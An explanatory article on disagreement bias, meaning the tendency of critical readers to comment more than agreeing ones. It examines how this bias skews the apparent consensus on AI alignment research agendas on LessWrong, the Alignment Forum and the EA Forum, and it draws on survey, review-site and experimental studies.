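# Disagreement Bias in Public Feedback and the Perceived Consensus on AI Alignment Research Agendas

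## Alignment research agendas and where people comment on them

Disagreement bias in public feedback is the excess of critical opinion that appears when readers who disagree with a text respond to it more often than readers who agree. It is especially relevant to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because alignment researchers argue about each other's plans largely in the open, on web forums and social media as well as in papers. People who want to know what "the field" thinks of a plan often just read the comments. Whether that works depends on who is allowed to comment, what the sites count, and whom the reader means by "the field".

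### Research agendas

Alignment researchers have no agreed method for keeping very capable AI systems safe, and they are split among many research agendas. A research agenda is a programme of work on making AI systems safe, together with a claim, called a theory of change, about why the work should help. Critics may doubt that the work will succeed, or accept that it will but doubt that success would make anything safer. The second doubt is hard to settle by experiment, which leaves a lot of room for opinion.

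Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a catalogue of some 800 links that sorts the field by agenda. Four examples, the first two from that catalogue, give an idea of the spread:

- Pragmatic interpretability, in the *Shallow Review*'s description, applies lightweight tools for reading and steering a model's internal activity to concrete problems such as detecting hidden goals, in the hope of getting usable monitoring tools quickly.
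- Capability evaluation, in the *Shallow Review*'s terms, means building tools that can check whether a model has a certain ability or propensity.
- Scalable oversight, as a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI defines it in *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), aims at alignment where people cannot practically judge a system's outputs directly, for example by having models debate each other.
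- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what a goal-directed agent is, including one that forms part of the world it reasons about; its proponents think that nobody can reliably align a kind of system that nobody can yet describe.

The number of people working on these agendas varies widely. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time workers are "in some sense" adjusting models' behaviour by optimising their outputs, while 10 to 50 work on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. An agenda with more workers does not necessarily get more attention on a forum.

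### Where people respond

Much of the debate about alignment research agendas takes place on LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better. Its users took an early interest in AI risk because Yudkowsky worked on it. Anyone can read the forum. Opening an account requires a username and an email address, and LessWrong estimates that it takes less than thirty seconds. Many regular users write under pseudonyms.

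New users take longer to get heard on LessWrong, where moderators review their first post and first comment before either goes live. The site also warns them that it holds them to a particularly high standard when they write about AI. After that, how often they can comment depends on their karma, a points score. According to Raemon's *pro tips for commenting on LessWrong*, as of January 2025 an account with less than 5 karma could write three comments a day, and one with a negative total could write one. Authors with enough karma (50 for a post on their personal blog, 2,000 for one on the front page) may also delete comments under their own posts or ban particular people from commenting. Readers see the thread after all this filtering. Since 2026, LessWrong has also required authors to put text that a language model substantially wrote into a marked block.

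Far more people read LessWrong than write on it. The emails that carry the posts its moderators pick each week had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically over half opened them. If a hundred people commented on such a post, which would be a very busy thread, they would equal less than 1% of the number who opened the email.

The AI Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018 for researchers, is much more restrictive. In 2021, some 50 to 100 members could post and comment without review, and administrators told professional alignment researchers that even really great work did not guarantee them membership. According to the forum's guidance for non-members, anyone else can submit a post or comment, which is live on LessWrong while they wait up to three days for a decision. Since Alignment Forum posts also appear automatically on LessWrong, one post can have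 a short discussion among vetted researchers and a longer one open to any account.

In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher described co-writing a 2021 overview of interpretability papers and being listed as an author on the post, but being unable to answer any comments there because they were not a member of the Forum. An administrator replied that the team accepts almost no applications and prefers to invite people. The Forum has since let people join the discussion of their own promoted posts.

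The EA Forum is a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and many people in it regard AI as a leading risk. Users need no karma to post, comment or vote, though a moderator checks each new user's first post before it reaches the front page. Here too, users choose the names they appear under. Authors can publish the same piece on the EA Forum and LessWrong with one setting, but each copy has its own comment section, so the same argument about an agenda can be received well on one site and poorly on the other. When the EA Forum's software classifies a draft as criticism, it shows the author a tip about sharing the draft first with the people it criticises, a feature announced in the 2023 *Forum feature update*.

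Research papers usually come out first as preprints, which authors post online before journal or conference review. The main preprint server, arXiv, has no comment section, so people react elsewhere, chiefly on X (formerly Twitter). Anyone with an account can reply there, under a real or invented name. Readers see the replies in an order that an algorithm picks for them, along with counts of likes and reposts. They can show approval by pressing "like", but generally have to write something to show disapproval.

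Conference reviewers have much less choice than forum commenters about whether to respond. Large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR assign each submission to several reviewers, who score it and write anonymous reviews. ICLR publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, while NeurIPS publishes them mainly for accepted papers. Reviewers also consider a narrower question than commenters do. A paper can be sound and new enough to accept even if the agenda behind it will never make any AI system safer.

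### Karma and agreement votes

Both forums let users vote in two ways. A karma vote rates the value of a contribution. LessWrong asks people to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. A separate agreement vote records whether the voter agrees, so a reader can mark a comment as both worth reading and wrong.

A karma score is a weighted sum of votes, so it does not show how many people liked something. Users with more karma cast heavier votes, and anyone can cast a strong vote by holding the button down. In the EA Forum's worked example, one upvote (+1), three strong upvotes (+2 each) and one downvote (−1) produce a score of 6 from five votes. Higher karma keeps a post near the top of the front page for longer and adds to the author's personal total, which determines the weight of the author's own votes. Agreement votes, which the EA Forum adopted from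 LessWrong in 2022, do not affect karma or the order of comments on either site. The difference matters for newcomers because a run of downvotes, unlike a run of disagreement votes, can reduce the number of comments they may write.

The sites differ in where they offer the second vote:

| | Karma vote | Agreement vote |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post | yes | no |
| LessWrong comment | yes | yes, since 2022 |
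| EA Forum post | yes | yes, since October 2023 |
| EA Forum comment | yes | yes, since 2022; no strong votes since 2023 |

Neither forum shows readers who cast these votes, although the EA Forum does attach names to its other reactions.

The "no" in the first row is a problem because people usually set out or attack an agenda in posts. Suppose a LessWrong post argues for scalable oversight. A researcher who finds it convincing may upvote it, and so may one who finds it mistaken but well argued, and the score adds the two votes together. A reader who wants to show disagreement has to comment or downvote, and a downvote looks the same as a complaint about quality.

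It is unclear how much karma reflects agreement in practice. Raemon, who helps moderate LessWrong, thinks that well-argued dissent does very well there, and points out that for a long time the site's most upvoted post was a critique of the Singularity Institute, the organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. But Raemon also says that weak comments usually end up somewhat above zero if they side with the local consensus and somewhat below if they oppose it. If that is right, karma reflects both quality and agreement, and agreement distorts it most for mediocre writing. This is one moderator's impression from daily work on the site, not the result of a count. What people take karma to mean still matters, because the AI Alignment Forum's founders listed "distributed rating of quality", which they glossed as peer review, among the reasons a forum might serve the field better than journals.

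### Held, expressed and attributed views

The claim that "people have soured on" an agenda could refer to held, expressed, or attributed views. Held views are what members of a target population actually think, whether or not they have told anyone. The target population is the defined group whose views one wants to know, such as everyone paid to do alignment research. Expressed views are the opinions that appear in public, from members of that population and from anyone else who comments. Attributed views, also called perceived consensus, are what people believe most of the population thinks. These beliefs can be wrong.

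Suppose 200 people are paid to work on alignment, and 120 of them (60 per cent) think a certain agenda is promising. A post about it draws comments from nine of the 200 and from six hobbyists. Ten of the fifteen commenters are critical, so support in the thread is 33 per cent. A student reads the thread and concludes that hardly anyone in the field still believes in the agenda. This can happen without anyone lying. The other 191 researchers may have been busy, had nothing to add, or had their own reasons to stay off the forum.

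The student's mistake matters because people act on perceived consensus, and newcomers use it to choose topics. The AI Alignment Forum's FAQ recommends four introductory series, starting with *Embedded Agency*, an agent foundations series by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. One commenter who found the list in late 2021 recalled taking it "quite seriously/literally". They started at the top, found the series a confusing introduction, and did not realise for a while that there was anything important to read beyond the four. The commenter noted that this was only one case, but readers could easily mistake a short list on an official page for the field's opinion of what counts.

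Arb Research compiles its much longer list partly to help new researchers learn the field, and many of its entries link to standing critiques of an agenda. The entries have no matching line for endorsements, though the names and funders they list give some indication of support. A newcomer who relies on such a list will find objections to an agenda more easily than the approval of people who have no reason to write a post about it.

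A researcher who mistakes a dozen hostile comments for the consensus of the field may drop a project that most colleagues would have liked to see finished, or spend months answering an objection that few of them share. In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved away from sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into readable parts, and published the negative results behind the decision. Other researchers can check such results, which makes them a better reason to drop a project than hostile comments or a general sense that the field has moved on.

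Funders also have a use for perceived consensus, since no grantmaker can assess every agenda from scratch. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) paid for Arb Research's catalogue. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) report a high level of expert agreement on the priorities and write that they hope the document will inform research funding. These examples show that a funder has paid to find out what the field believes and that people who write such summaries expect funders to read them, but not that any particular grant depended on what the funder thought the field believed.

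The Singapore document also shows how many different groups can be called "the alignment community". Casper and Mindermann drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, who work at AI companies such as Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, at government safety institutes, at universities and in civil society. The Alignment Forum had about as many members in 2021, or fewer, and they were researchers whom existing members already rated highly. Its FAQ directs beginners to agent foundations first. The Singapore document's four main chapters cover risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, control and societal resilience, and none of their section headings mentions agent foundations. Part of the difference is due to age, since readers have complained that the FAQ's list is out of date, and part is due to purpose, since the FAQ is for students and the Singapore document is for governments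 and companies. Even so, a poll on agent foundations could easily produce different results in the two groups, and different results again among all paid alignment researchers or among LessWrong voters, who need no job or training in the field.

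## How unequal comment rates change the apparent balance of opinion

In the simplest case, the size of the disagreement bias in a thread depends on a single ratio.

### The odds formula

Suppose 1,000 people read a post that defends a research agenda, and 700 agree with it while 300 disagree. If 1% of those who agree and 4% of those who disagree leave a comment, the thread has seven comments in favour and twelve against, so 63% of commenters disagree, compared with 30% of readers.

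The comment rate is the share of readers holding a given view who post a comment. The response ratio, k, is the comment rate of readers who disagree divided by that of readers who agree. In this example, k is 4. Its effect is easiest to see in the odds of disagreement, which are the number who disagree divided by the number who agree. The odds are 0.43 (300/700) among readers and four times as high, 1.71 (12/7), among commenters.

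The same holds for any numbers. Let N be the number of readers, d the share who disagree, and r₁ and r₂ the comment rates of disagreeing and agreeing readers. The thread will have about N × d × r₁ commenters who disagree and N × (1 − d) × r₂ who agree. Dividing one by the other gives:

**odds among commenters = d/(1 − d) × r₁/r₂ = odds among readers × k**

*The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) studies ratings on the auction site eBay with a model that also multiplies how common an experience is by how often people report it.

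N and the overall level of commenting both drop out of the formula. If 10% of agreeing readers and 40% of disagreeing readers commented, the thread would have 70 comments in favour and 120 against, so it would still be 63% critical. Getting more people to comment makes the thread more representative only if it brings the two rates closer together.

Converting the odds back into percentages gives the share of commenters who disagree:

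| Readers who disagree | k = 0.5 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 31% | 53% |
| 20% | 11% | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 30% | 18% | 46% | 63% | 81% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 80% | 91% |

If critics comment at four times the rate of supporters (k = 4), comments split evenly when only 20% of readers disagree. Among 1,000 readers, 1% of the 800 supporters and 4% of the 200 critics would comment, which is eight people from each side. A thread that suggests an evenly divided field could therefore come from a readership with four supporters for every critic. Near-unanimity would still be visible at the same k. If 2% of readers disagreed, they would make up only about 8% of commenters.

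### When supporters comment more

If k is below 1, critics are underrepresented in the comments instead. If the two rates in the example are swapped, so that 4% of agreeing readers and 1% of disagreeing readers comment, the thread has 28 comments in favour and three against. Critics then make up about 10% of commenters but 30% of readers.

eBay in 2002 was an extreme case of this. In the 51,062 rare-coin auctions that Dellarocas and Wood examined, 99% of the ratings buyers left were positive. Yet Dellarocas and Wood estimated that only about 80% of buyers were satisfied. In their simpler model, satisfied buyers left a rating 82% of the time, very dissatisfied buyers 41% of the time, and mildly dissatisfied buyers less than 2% of the time. Taking all the dissatisfied buyers together, k works out at about 0.05, so a satisfied buyer was some twenty times as likely to leave a rating as a dissatisfied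 one. Buyers had a reason to keep quiet, because a seller could answer a bad rating with a bad rating of the buyer.

These estimates are of something nobody observed directly, and they assume that traders either rated truthfully or did not rate at all. But the gap is so wide that moderate errors in the estimates would not reverse it. A friendly thread about a research agenda could be misleading in the same way if critics expected speaking up to harm them.

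### Why a larger audience does not help

Suppose the post has 100,000 readers instead of 1,000. The thread now has 700 comments in favour and 1,200 against, so 63% of commenters still disagree. Chance will typically move the critical share by about 11 percentage points in either direction with 19 commenters, and by about one with 1,900. The larger thread therefore gives a more precise estimate of opinion among commenters, but it doesn't correct for the difference between commenters and readers.

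The American magazine *Literary Digest* found this out in 1936, when it mailed about 10 million postcard ballots for the presidential election, got nearly 2.4 million back, and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote. Textbooks usually blame the mailing list, which came largely from telephone directories and car registers and so over-represented well-off people.

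*“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) attributes most of the error to unequal response instead. A 1937 Gallup poll had asked people whether they had received one of the magazine's ballots and whether they had returned it. After reweighting the answers, Lusinchi estimated that 43% of the people on the mailing list supported Landon, compared with 57% of those who replied. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters had returned their ballots, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's. That implies a k of only about 1.7 in Landon's favour, but it was enough to reverse the result. Lusinchi attributes 13.7 points of the magazine's 19.6-point error to unequal response and 5.9 to the list.

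The estimate depends on what 764 people remembered months later, in a poll that did not sample at random, and Lusinchi does not regard it as definitive. Still, the magazine's forecast was wrong even though it received far more replies than a forum thread gets comments.

Audience size might also affect comment rates. In *Silence and Noise* (2026), a survey of 390 people, social media users in larger online communities were more likely to keep their opinions to themselves. This would change k only if one side withheld its opinions more than the other.

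### Counting comments and counting people

Now suppose that each of the twelve critics comments three times instead of once, while the seven supporters still comment once each. The thread has 43 comments, of which 36 (84%) are critical. The critics are still 63% of the commenters and 30% of the readers.

Counting comments rather than commenters multiplies k by a second ratio, the number of comments per critic divided by the number per supporter. Here the odds that a comment is critical are 3/7 × 4 × 3, or 36/7. Replies from a post's author can shift the count the other way. If the author replied once to each of the twelve critics, there would be 19 comments in favour and 36 against, and the critical share would fall to 65% with no new supporters.

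A few heavy users often write a large share of the comments in a comment section. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) analysed 260 million comments that 6.2 million users left on South Korea's largest news platform between 2008 and 2020. The most active 10% of commenters wrote half of the comments, and the least active half wrote 15%. The imbalance was greatest under political stories and grew with a story's popularity. Heavy commenters were also more likely to be hostile. If forums follow the same pattern, counting comments will mislead most on the busiest posts, which people are also most likely to cite as evidence of the community's mood.

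People seem to be bad at making this correction in their heads. ScienceBlog describes research in which participants guessed that toxic users wrote 38% of the content on Reddit, close to the true figure of 33%. But they greatly overestimated the number of toxic users, who made up only 3% of all users.

On LessWrong or the EA Forum, a reader can remove most of this error by counting usernames instead of comments, though a few people may have two accounts. Because this doesn't correct for k, the critical share in the example falls only from 84% to 63%, which is still more than double the true share.

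### Strength of feeling

The 700 readers who agree with the post will not all agree equally strongly. Suppose 100 agree strongly and 4% of them comment, while 600 agree mildly and 0.5% of them comment. Among the 300 who disagree, suppose 100 disagree strongly and 10% of them comment, while 200 disagree mildly and 1% of them comment. There are still seven supporters and twelve critics in the comments, but 14 of these 19 commenters (74%) hold strong views, compared with 20% of readers.

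The breakdown also shows that a large k doesn't prove that disagreement itself makes people comment. Among people with strong views, critics are 2.5 times as likely to comment as supporters, and among people with mild views, they are twice as likely. The overall ratio is 4 because a larger share of critics than supporters in this example have strong views, and people with strong views comment more whichever side they are on.

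Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, found this kind of gap in the middle of Amazon's ratings for books, DVDs and videos. Most products had many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and fewer in between. Even products that averaged three stars had peaks at both ends, so the average often hid a split between admirers and detractors. To test whether tastes were really so divided, the researchers had every participant in an experiment rate the same randomly chosen product. Most of those ratings fell near the middle, in a rough bell curve, while Amazon's ratings of that product were J-shaped.

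If enthusiasts and strong opponents comment at equally high rates, the apparent balance between the two sides may be roughly accurate, but the thread will still make the readership look more polarised than it is. This matters to someone choosing a research topic, because a field full of people who find an agenda mildly promising is quite different from one sharply divided over it.

The experiment also produced a lower average than Amazon's reviews. Hu and colleagues attribute this to who buys the product, since people who expect to dislike a book seldom buy it and so seldom review it. Similar selection can affect a post about an agenda. The people who choose to read 5,000 words on agent foundations may like it more than alignment researchers in general do, or may have come to argue. The odds formula relates commenters only to readers, so even a perfect correction for k would leave this difference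 between readers and researchers in place.

### Partial disagreement

The formula assumes that every reader either agrees or disagrees, but a post about an agenda usually makes several claims. A reader who accepts nine out of ten might reasonably comment only on the tenth, since listing the points of agreement would waste everyone's time. That reader agrees with 90% of the post but leaves only a critical comment.

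Suppose 14 of the readers who agree with the post join the original 19 commenters, but write only to object to a single claim. Someone who sorts the thread into positive and negative comments will find 26 critical commenters out of 33, or 79%, even though more than half of those critics support the agenda. This error comes from the sorting, and it would remain even if supporters and opponents of the agenda commented at the same rate.

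The apparent balance of opinion is more misleading when the objections are spread across different claims. If ten readers each reject a different one of the ten claims, nine of them support each claim. But the thread contains an objection to every claim, and a newcomer could easily conclude that no part of the argument holds up.

Research agendas are particularly prone to this because each comes with a theory of change, which is a chain of claims. An interpretability researcher might think the tools work and are worth building, but doubt that they will catch a model that is hiding something. If the researcher writes only about the doubt, the comment looks much like one from somebody who thinks the whole programme is a waste of time. Agreement votes do not solve the problem, because a voter gives a single verdict on a comment that may contain five claims.

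### When early comments change later ones

The formula also treats both comment rates as fixed before anyone posts, but people decide whether to comment after seeing what others have written. Suppose seeing twelve objections prompts seven more supporters to reply. Critics then fall from 63% to 46% of commenters, and k falls to 2. If the objections instead discourage four of the original seven supporters from commenting, critics rise to 80% and k to more than 9. The 1,000 readers hold the same opinions in both cases, so a value of k from one thread may be a poor guide to the next.

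There is evidence for effects in both directions. *Public Discourse in the Web Does Not Exhibit Group Polarization* (Wu and Huberman, 2008) reports that average ratings for 16,454 bestselling books on Amazon fell by about 0.4 stars over the first twenty reviews. Wu and Huberman tentatively suggest that people prefer to write reviews when they can make a difference. After a hundred five-star reviews, another one barely moves the average, while a one-star review moves it more. If they are right, people are responding partly to their disagreement with earlier reviews, not only to the book. Later buyers may also have liked the books less, but readers continued to find high ratings more helpful than low ones, which suggests to Wu and Huberman that overall opinion had not shifted as far as the reviews.

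*Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (Askalidis and Malthouse, 2016) compares ratings from two groups of customers at four online retailers. Ratings from customers who came to the site on their own, and could see earlier reviews, drifted downwards as reviews accumulated, while ratings from customers who followed an email link to a page without earlier reviews stayed flat. The groups differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing reviews, but it fits Wu and Huberman's explanation.

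On eBay, by contrast, Dellarocas and Wood estimated that a positive rating from the seller made a satisfied buyer about three times as likely to post a rating at any given moment afterwards, and a mildly dissatisfied buyer about a third as likely. *Modelling opinion misperception and the emergence of silence in online social system* (2023) uses simulations to show that, under simple assumptions, a few motivated people can push a majority who disagree with them into silence, wherever those few are in the network. The simulations don't measure how often this happens.

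Later contributions may also contain less independent judgement. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Endorsement Without New Evidence*, studied 198,275 votes in elections for Wikipedia administrators, where voters give a short public reason. Later voters offered less evidence and used more phrases such as "per above", apparently because earlier voters had already given the same reasons. They still had to post to be counted, whereas a LessWrong reader whose view has already been stated can cast an agreement vote or leave without responding, and a count of commenters will miss them.

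Comments can also change what readers believe. Theologis, Gionis and colleagues (2026), in *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media*, model a network in which people sometimes post and sometimes read, and shift their views towards the posts they see. Opinions in the model keep fluctuating around a long-run average. The model leaves out selective response, because each person's chance of posting stays the same when their opinion changes. The odds formula allows critics to post more but holds everyone's opinion fixed. In a long argument about an agenda, the comments will change some readers' minds, so the 30% who disagreed at the start may no longer be the right figure to compare the thread with.

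## Why disagreement draws more comments than agreement

The response ratio, k, results from readers each deciding whether to comment or move on. Most move on, which is usually sensible. A useful comment on a technical post can easily take half an hour, because the commenter has to read the post properly and check the point before making it. Commenting also ties their name or username to a position that others can attack or downvote.

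### What a comment adds

Readers who disagree with a post have more reason to comment than readers who agree. An objection gives other readers new information and might persuade the author, and a good one makes the commenter look sharp. Readers who agree have less to add because the post has already made the case. Commenting "I agree" may please the author, but it gives nobody a further reason to believe the post. Many readers who agree therefore say nothing publicly.

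A comment is worthwhile here when it adds something, whether or not it disagrees. A supporter with new evidence has as much reason to comment as a critic does, and a critic whose objection is already in the thread has as little reason as a supporter who simply agrees. If so, k should be high when critics each have a different complaint and lower when they share one, because once somebody has posted it the rest can upvote it.

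Voting takes little effort for people with nothing to add. Reddit users in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) were more willing to upvote a comment than to post it from their main account, and somewhat more willing to upvote views that fitted the community than views that did not. For *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026) built a mock social media feed with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing posts, and recorded which posts people opened to read in full and which they liked or shared. In one British and three American studies, people's politics were much more strongly linked to what they liked and shared than to what they read.

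Readers who agree with a LessWrong post tend to upvote it, while those who disagree tend to comment because posts have no separate button for disagreement.

### A custom of objecting

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks custom also keeps people from agreeing in public. His 2009 essay *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* describes a fundraising appeal he sent to several mailing lists on behalf of an unnamed nonprofit. The lists' readers were mostly programmers, science-fiction fans, libertarians and the like. Almost immediately, people began posting their reasons for not giving. Some questioned the organisation's mission. Others suggested different sources of money but did not volunteer to approach them.

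Donations were arriving at the same time, some with enthusiastic notes. One donor sent $111.11 after deciding to give one more hundred, one more ten and so on down to the penny. But no donor posted support to the lists. Each donor knew of no others, and the next day they found only arguments that they should not have donated. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a synagogue's annual appeal, where members called out their pledges from their seats and people with nothing to give kept quiet.

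Part of the explanation may be that the donors had already expressed their support by paying, which only the nonprofit could see. Not paying looks the same as not having read the email, so people who refused had to write down what they thought if they wanted anyone to know.

Yudkowsky puts more weight on what the community admired. Conference audiences expect one questioner after another to criticize the speaker's slides, but they would be alarmed if people queued at the microphone to say that they agreed with everything and that the speaker was brilliant. Yudkowsky argues that people in nonconformist circles show that they are clever and that they belong by thinking up objections, and that they get no such credit for agreeing. Such a group hears only some of its members' honest opinions because those who agree keep quiet, as doubters do in a cult.

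This is one person's recollection of an appeal they wrote, with no figures for how many people donated, objected or ignored it, so it cannot show that supporters outnumbered critics on those lists. Supporters may have stayed silent out of custom or because they had nothing to add, and the recollection gives no way to tell which. But "our kind" in the title includes LessWrong's own readers, and people were still linking to the essay in 2026, so at least some of them presumably recognise the pattern.

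### Experiments on selective response

Selective response is the tendency to reply to some content more than other content, especially content one disagrees with. Buder, Zimmermann and Buttliere (2023), in *Online Interaction Turns the Congeniality Bias Into an Uncongeniality Bias*, tested for it in three online experiments with 320 German students in total. All three used invented forum comments about alternative medicine, a subject German newspaper readers argue about fiercely.

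In Study 1, 96 students read 24 comments, half of them for alternative medicine and half against. They then said whether they wanted to reply to each comment, and had to write a reply if they said yes. The researchers measured the conflict between a student and a comment as the distance between their positions, in standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation multiplied the odds of a reply by 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.54). Emotional language in the comment made no clear difference. According to two coders' ratings of the 553 replies, students who answered comments far from their own view were generally arguing against them.

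If a student replied to 20% of the comments that matched their own view, an odds ratio of 1.35 per unit implies that they would reply to about 31% of comments two units away, which makes k about 1.6 rather than 1.35. With that k, critics who were 30% of a post's readers would be about 40% of its commenters. That distortion is noticeable, but much milder than a k of 4 would produce.

Earlier experiments had mostly found that people prefer content they agree with. Study 2 suggests that both findings are right, because people choose differently when they read and when they reply. Buder and colleagues showed 118 students 16 of the comments. On a four-point scale, about half rated how much they wanted to read more about each comment, and the rest rated how much they wanted to reply to it. Each unit of conflict lowered the wish to read more by 0.27 points and raised the wish to reply by 0.20.

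Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz found the same split among adults in 2024 and named it the confrontation effect. In one experiment, they showed 802 people tweets about COVID-19 vaccines (Dolan, 2024, *The confrontation effect revealed*). Participants were more likely to comment on a tweet that contradicted their views, but less likely to follow its author. A critical commenter may therefore have no lasting interest in the subject.

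Mochon and Schwartz also ran the test on Facebook, where they paid to show posts about gun control, Obamacare and Donald Trump to liberal and conservative users. More than 500,000 Americans saw political posts in the research, according to Tulane University's *Rage clicks*. Users clicked and commented more on the posts that opposed their politics. Mochon told Dolan that in some situations users were four times as likely to engage with content they disagreed with. That figure includes clicks as well as comments and describes some situations, not the average, so it does not imply a k of 4.

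### What makes the tendency stronger or weaker

According to the journal's summary, Mochon and Schwartz (OBHDP, 2024) attribute this pattern to outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust that pushes people to fight back. Two of their other results fit this explanation. Facebook posts that called for action on gun control drew more engagement from opponents than posts that gave information. When 803 people read tweets about either vaccines or smartphone brands, they were more likely to reply to tweets they disagreed with, but only when the subject was vaccines.

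People may also comment because it makes them feel better. In a further experiment with 400 people, participants who could comment on a tweet that went against their politics felt less outraged afterwards than participants who could not. If people comment partly for this relief, some will post an objection even when an earlier comment has already made it.

Whether people want to reply also depends on how good they think the opposing argument is. In Buder and colleagues' Study 2, students were especially keen to answer opposing comments they thought were poor. When they thought a comment was good, disagreeing with it made no difference to whether they wanted to reply.

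In Study 3, students saw 12 comments that were either evenly split or divided nine to three, with the majority either sharing or opposing the student's view. The average wish to reply hardly differed between the groups, but whom the students wanted to answer did. When most comments shared their view, students were more eager to answer opponents than when the comments were evenly split, with each unit of conflict raising their wish to reply by 0.37 points more on a six-point scale. When most comments opposed their view, the preference for answering opponents appeared to vanish. Buder and colleagues conclude that being in a minority made the students less confrontational without silencing them.

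The evidence for the hostile half of this result is weak. The researchers dropped 57 students based on an imprecise question meant to check whether they had noticed the balance of opinion. That left 106 in the main analysis, only 20 of them in the hostile group. The difference between the hostile and balanced groups could be due to chance (p = 0.065), although it persisted when the researchers included the dropped students. If the difference is real, k will vary between posts on the same forum. A post that goes against the forum's majority will attract a disproportionate number of objections, while dissenters will be less likely to object to a post that supports the majority.

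Pooled across the three studies, disagreement had a small effect on replying (a standardised effect of 0.16, where 0.2 is the conventional benchmark for "small"). The participants were students, mostly women, answering questions about one topic, and in Studies 2 and 3 they only rated how much they wanted to reply. Buder and colleagues expect a much stronger effect in real discussions, based on a forum analysis that was still under way when they published.

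### Opposing posts in real communities

In *How do climate change skeptics engage with opposing views?*, Oswald and Bright (2021) studied the Reddit community r/climateskeptics. About one in ten of its more than 50,000 posts supported the scientific consensus on climate change or attacked climate sceptics. These opposing posts drew 100% more comments than the others in a hand-coded sample of 3,000, and 77% more in the full set, which was coded automatically. Their scores were about 70% lower. Reddit posts with high scores usually get many comments, but members of this community voted opposing posts down while arguing with them.

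The result gives a rough estimate of k if both kinds of post had equally many readers and each comment came from a different person. If every reader was a sceptic, twice as many comments on opposing posts would mean that readers commented at twice the rate when they disagreed, so k would be 2. If a fifth of the readers accepted the consensus, they would have written some of the comments on the sceptical posts, and k would have to be 3.5.

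Those assumptions are generous, because Oswald and Bright did not record whether each comment agreed or disagreed with the post, and a long quarrel between two people would raise the comment count without adding any commenters. Quarrels seem likely, since the people who commented on opposing posts were forum regulars, with about 40% more past contributions than those who commented on other posts. Comments under opposing posts were worded no more negatively than those under other posts, so the extra activity was not just abuse.

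Other evidence from real discussions also suggests that people participate more when they disagree. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse* describes an experiment in which 520 Americans discussed politics in private Reddit groups for four weeks. Participants who saw a wider gap between their own opinion and the group's were more active. Buder's 2026 conference abstract, *From Selective Exposure to Selective Response*, lists factors that may change the strength of the effect, including how much people know about the topic and how confident they are in that knowledge. The programme for the same session mentions Gerrit Anders's study of comments on the German news site *Der Spiegel*, whose users were more likely to engage with views they opposed.

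### People who comment often

Some people comment far more than others on almost anything, and they differ from the rest. *The Distorting Prism of Social Media* (Kim, Guess and colleagues, 2021) compared commenters with non-commenters in three national surveys of Americans. People who often commented on politics scored 12 to 24 percentage points higher on interest in politics. They were also stronger partisans, had more polarised opinions, and were more inclined to form opinions about things in general.

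Kim and colleagues then estimated what a comment section would look like if everybody took part. They showed 2,200 people real news posts from Facebook and asked each person to write a comment, including those who said they normally wouldn't. Software rated the comments for toxicity, meaning roughly how likely a reader would be to call them rude or disrespectful. The average was 0.19 for this representative sample and 0.33, or 77% higher, for the comments that Facebook users had actually left on news posts.

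This study is often relevant to arguments about comment sections, but it is weaker evidence about k than it might seem. Toxic comments don't necessarily disagree with the article, since people can be rude about a politician whom the article also attacks. Partisans on both sides comment more, which need not make a thread more critical. The gap in rudeness was also not entirely due to who comments. When daily commenters and people who never commented did the same survey task, the daily commenters' answers were only slightly more toxic, so something about Facebook itself may have made people ruder. In another part of the survey, people who saw very toxic comments before writing their own wrote more toxic ones, although seeing other comments did not change how willing they were to write.

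For k to rise, keen commenters must be critical more often than other readers are. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) gives an example from Facebook, where users in conservative areas commented on racial justice posts at higher rates than users in progressive areas but clicked fewer reactions such as "like". On an alignment forum, the equivalent might be a few regulars who dislike an agenda and comment on every post about it.

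### When most replies agree

Replies can be mostly supportive even when people choose whether to respond. In *Cutting out the middleman?*, Peña Alonso, Meso Ayerdi and colleagues (2026) analysed 42,066 replies to posts about the media by Elon Musk, the owner of X, from the eleven weeks between the 2024 US presidential election and the inauguration. A language model sorted the replies, and the researchers rechecked ambiguous ones by hand. About 61% agreed with Musk, 36% disagreed, and 3% were unclear.

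The most likely reason is that Musk's posts reach many people who already agree with him. By the odds formula, if enough readers agree with a post, most of the replies will too, at almost any k. The replies imply that about 23% of readers disagreed if k was 2, and about 13% if it was 4. Both values are plausible, but nobody surveyed the readers, so the sample is equally compatible with a k of 1, in which case about 38% disagreed.

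Supporters may also have had other reasons to reply. A fan might hope that Musk will notice them, or enjoy being seen on his side, even with nothing to add. eBay buyers also praised sellers far more readily than they criticised them. The sorting was imperfect too, because the model tended to misread sarcasm and could count a sarcastic "great point" as agreement.

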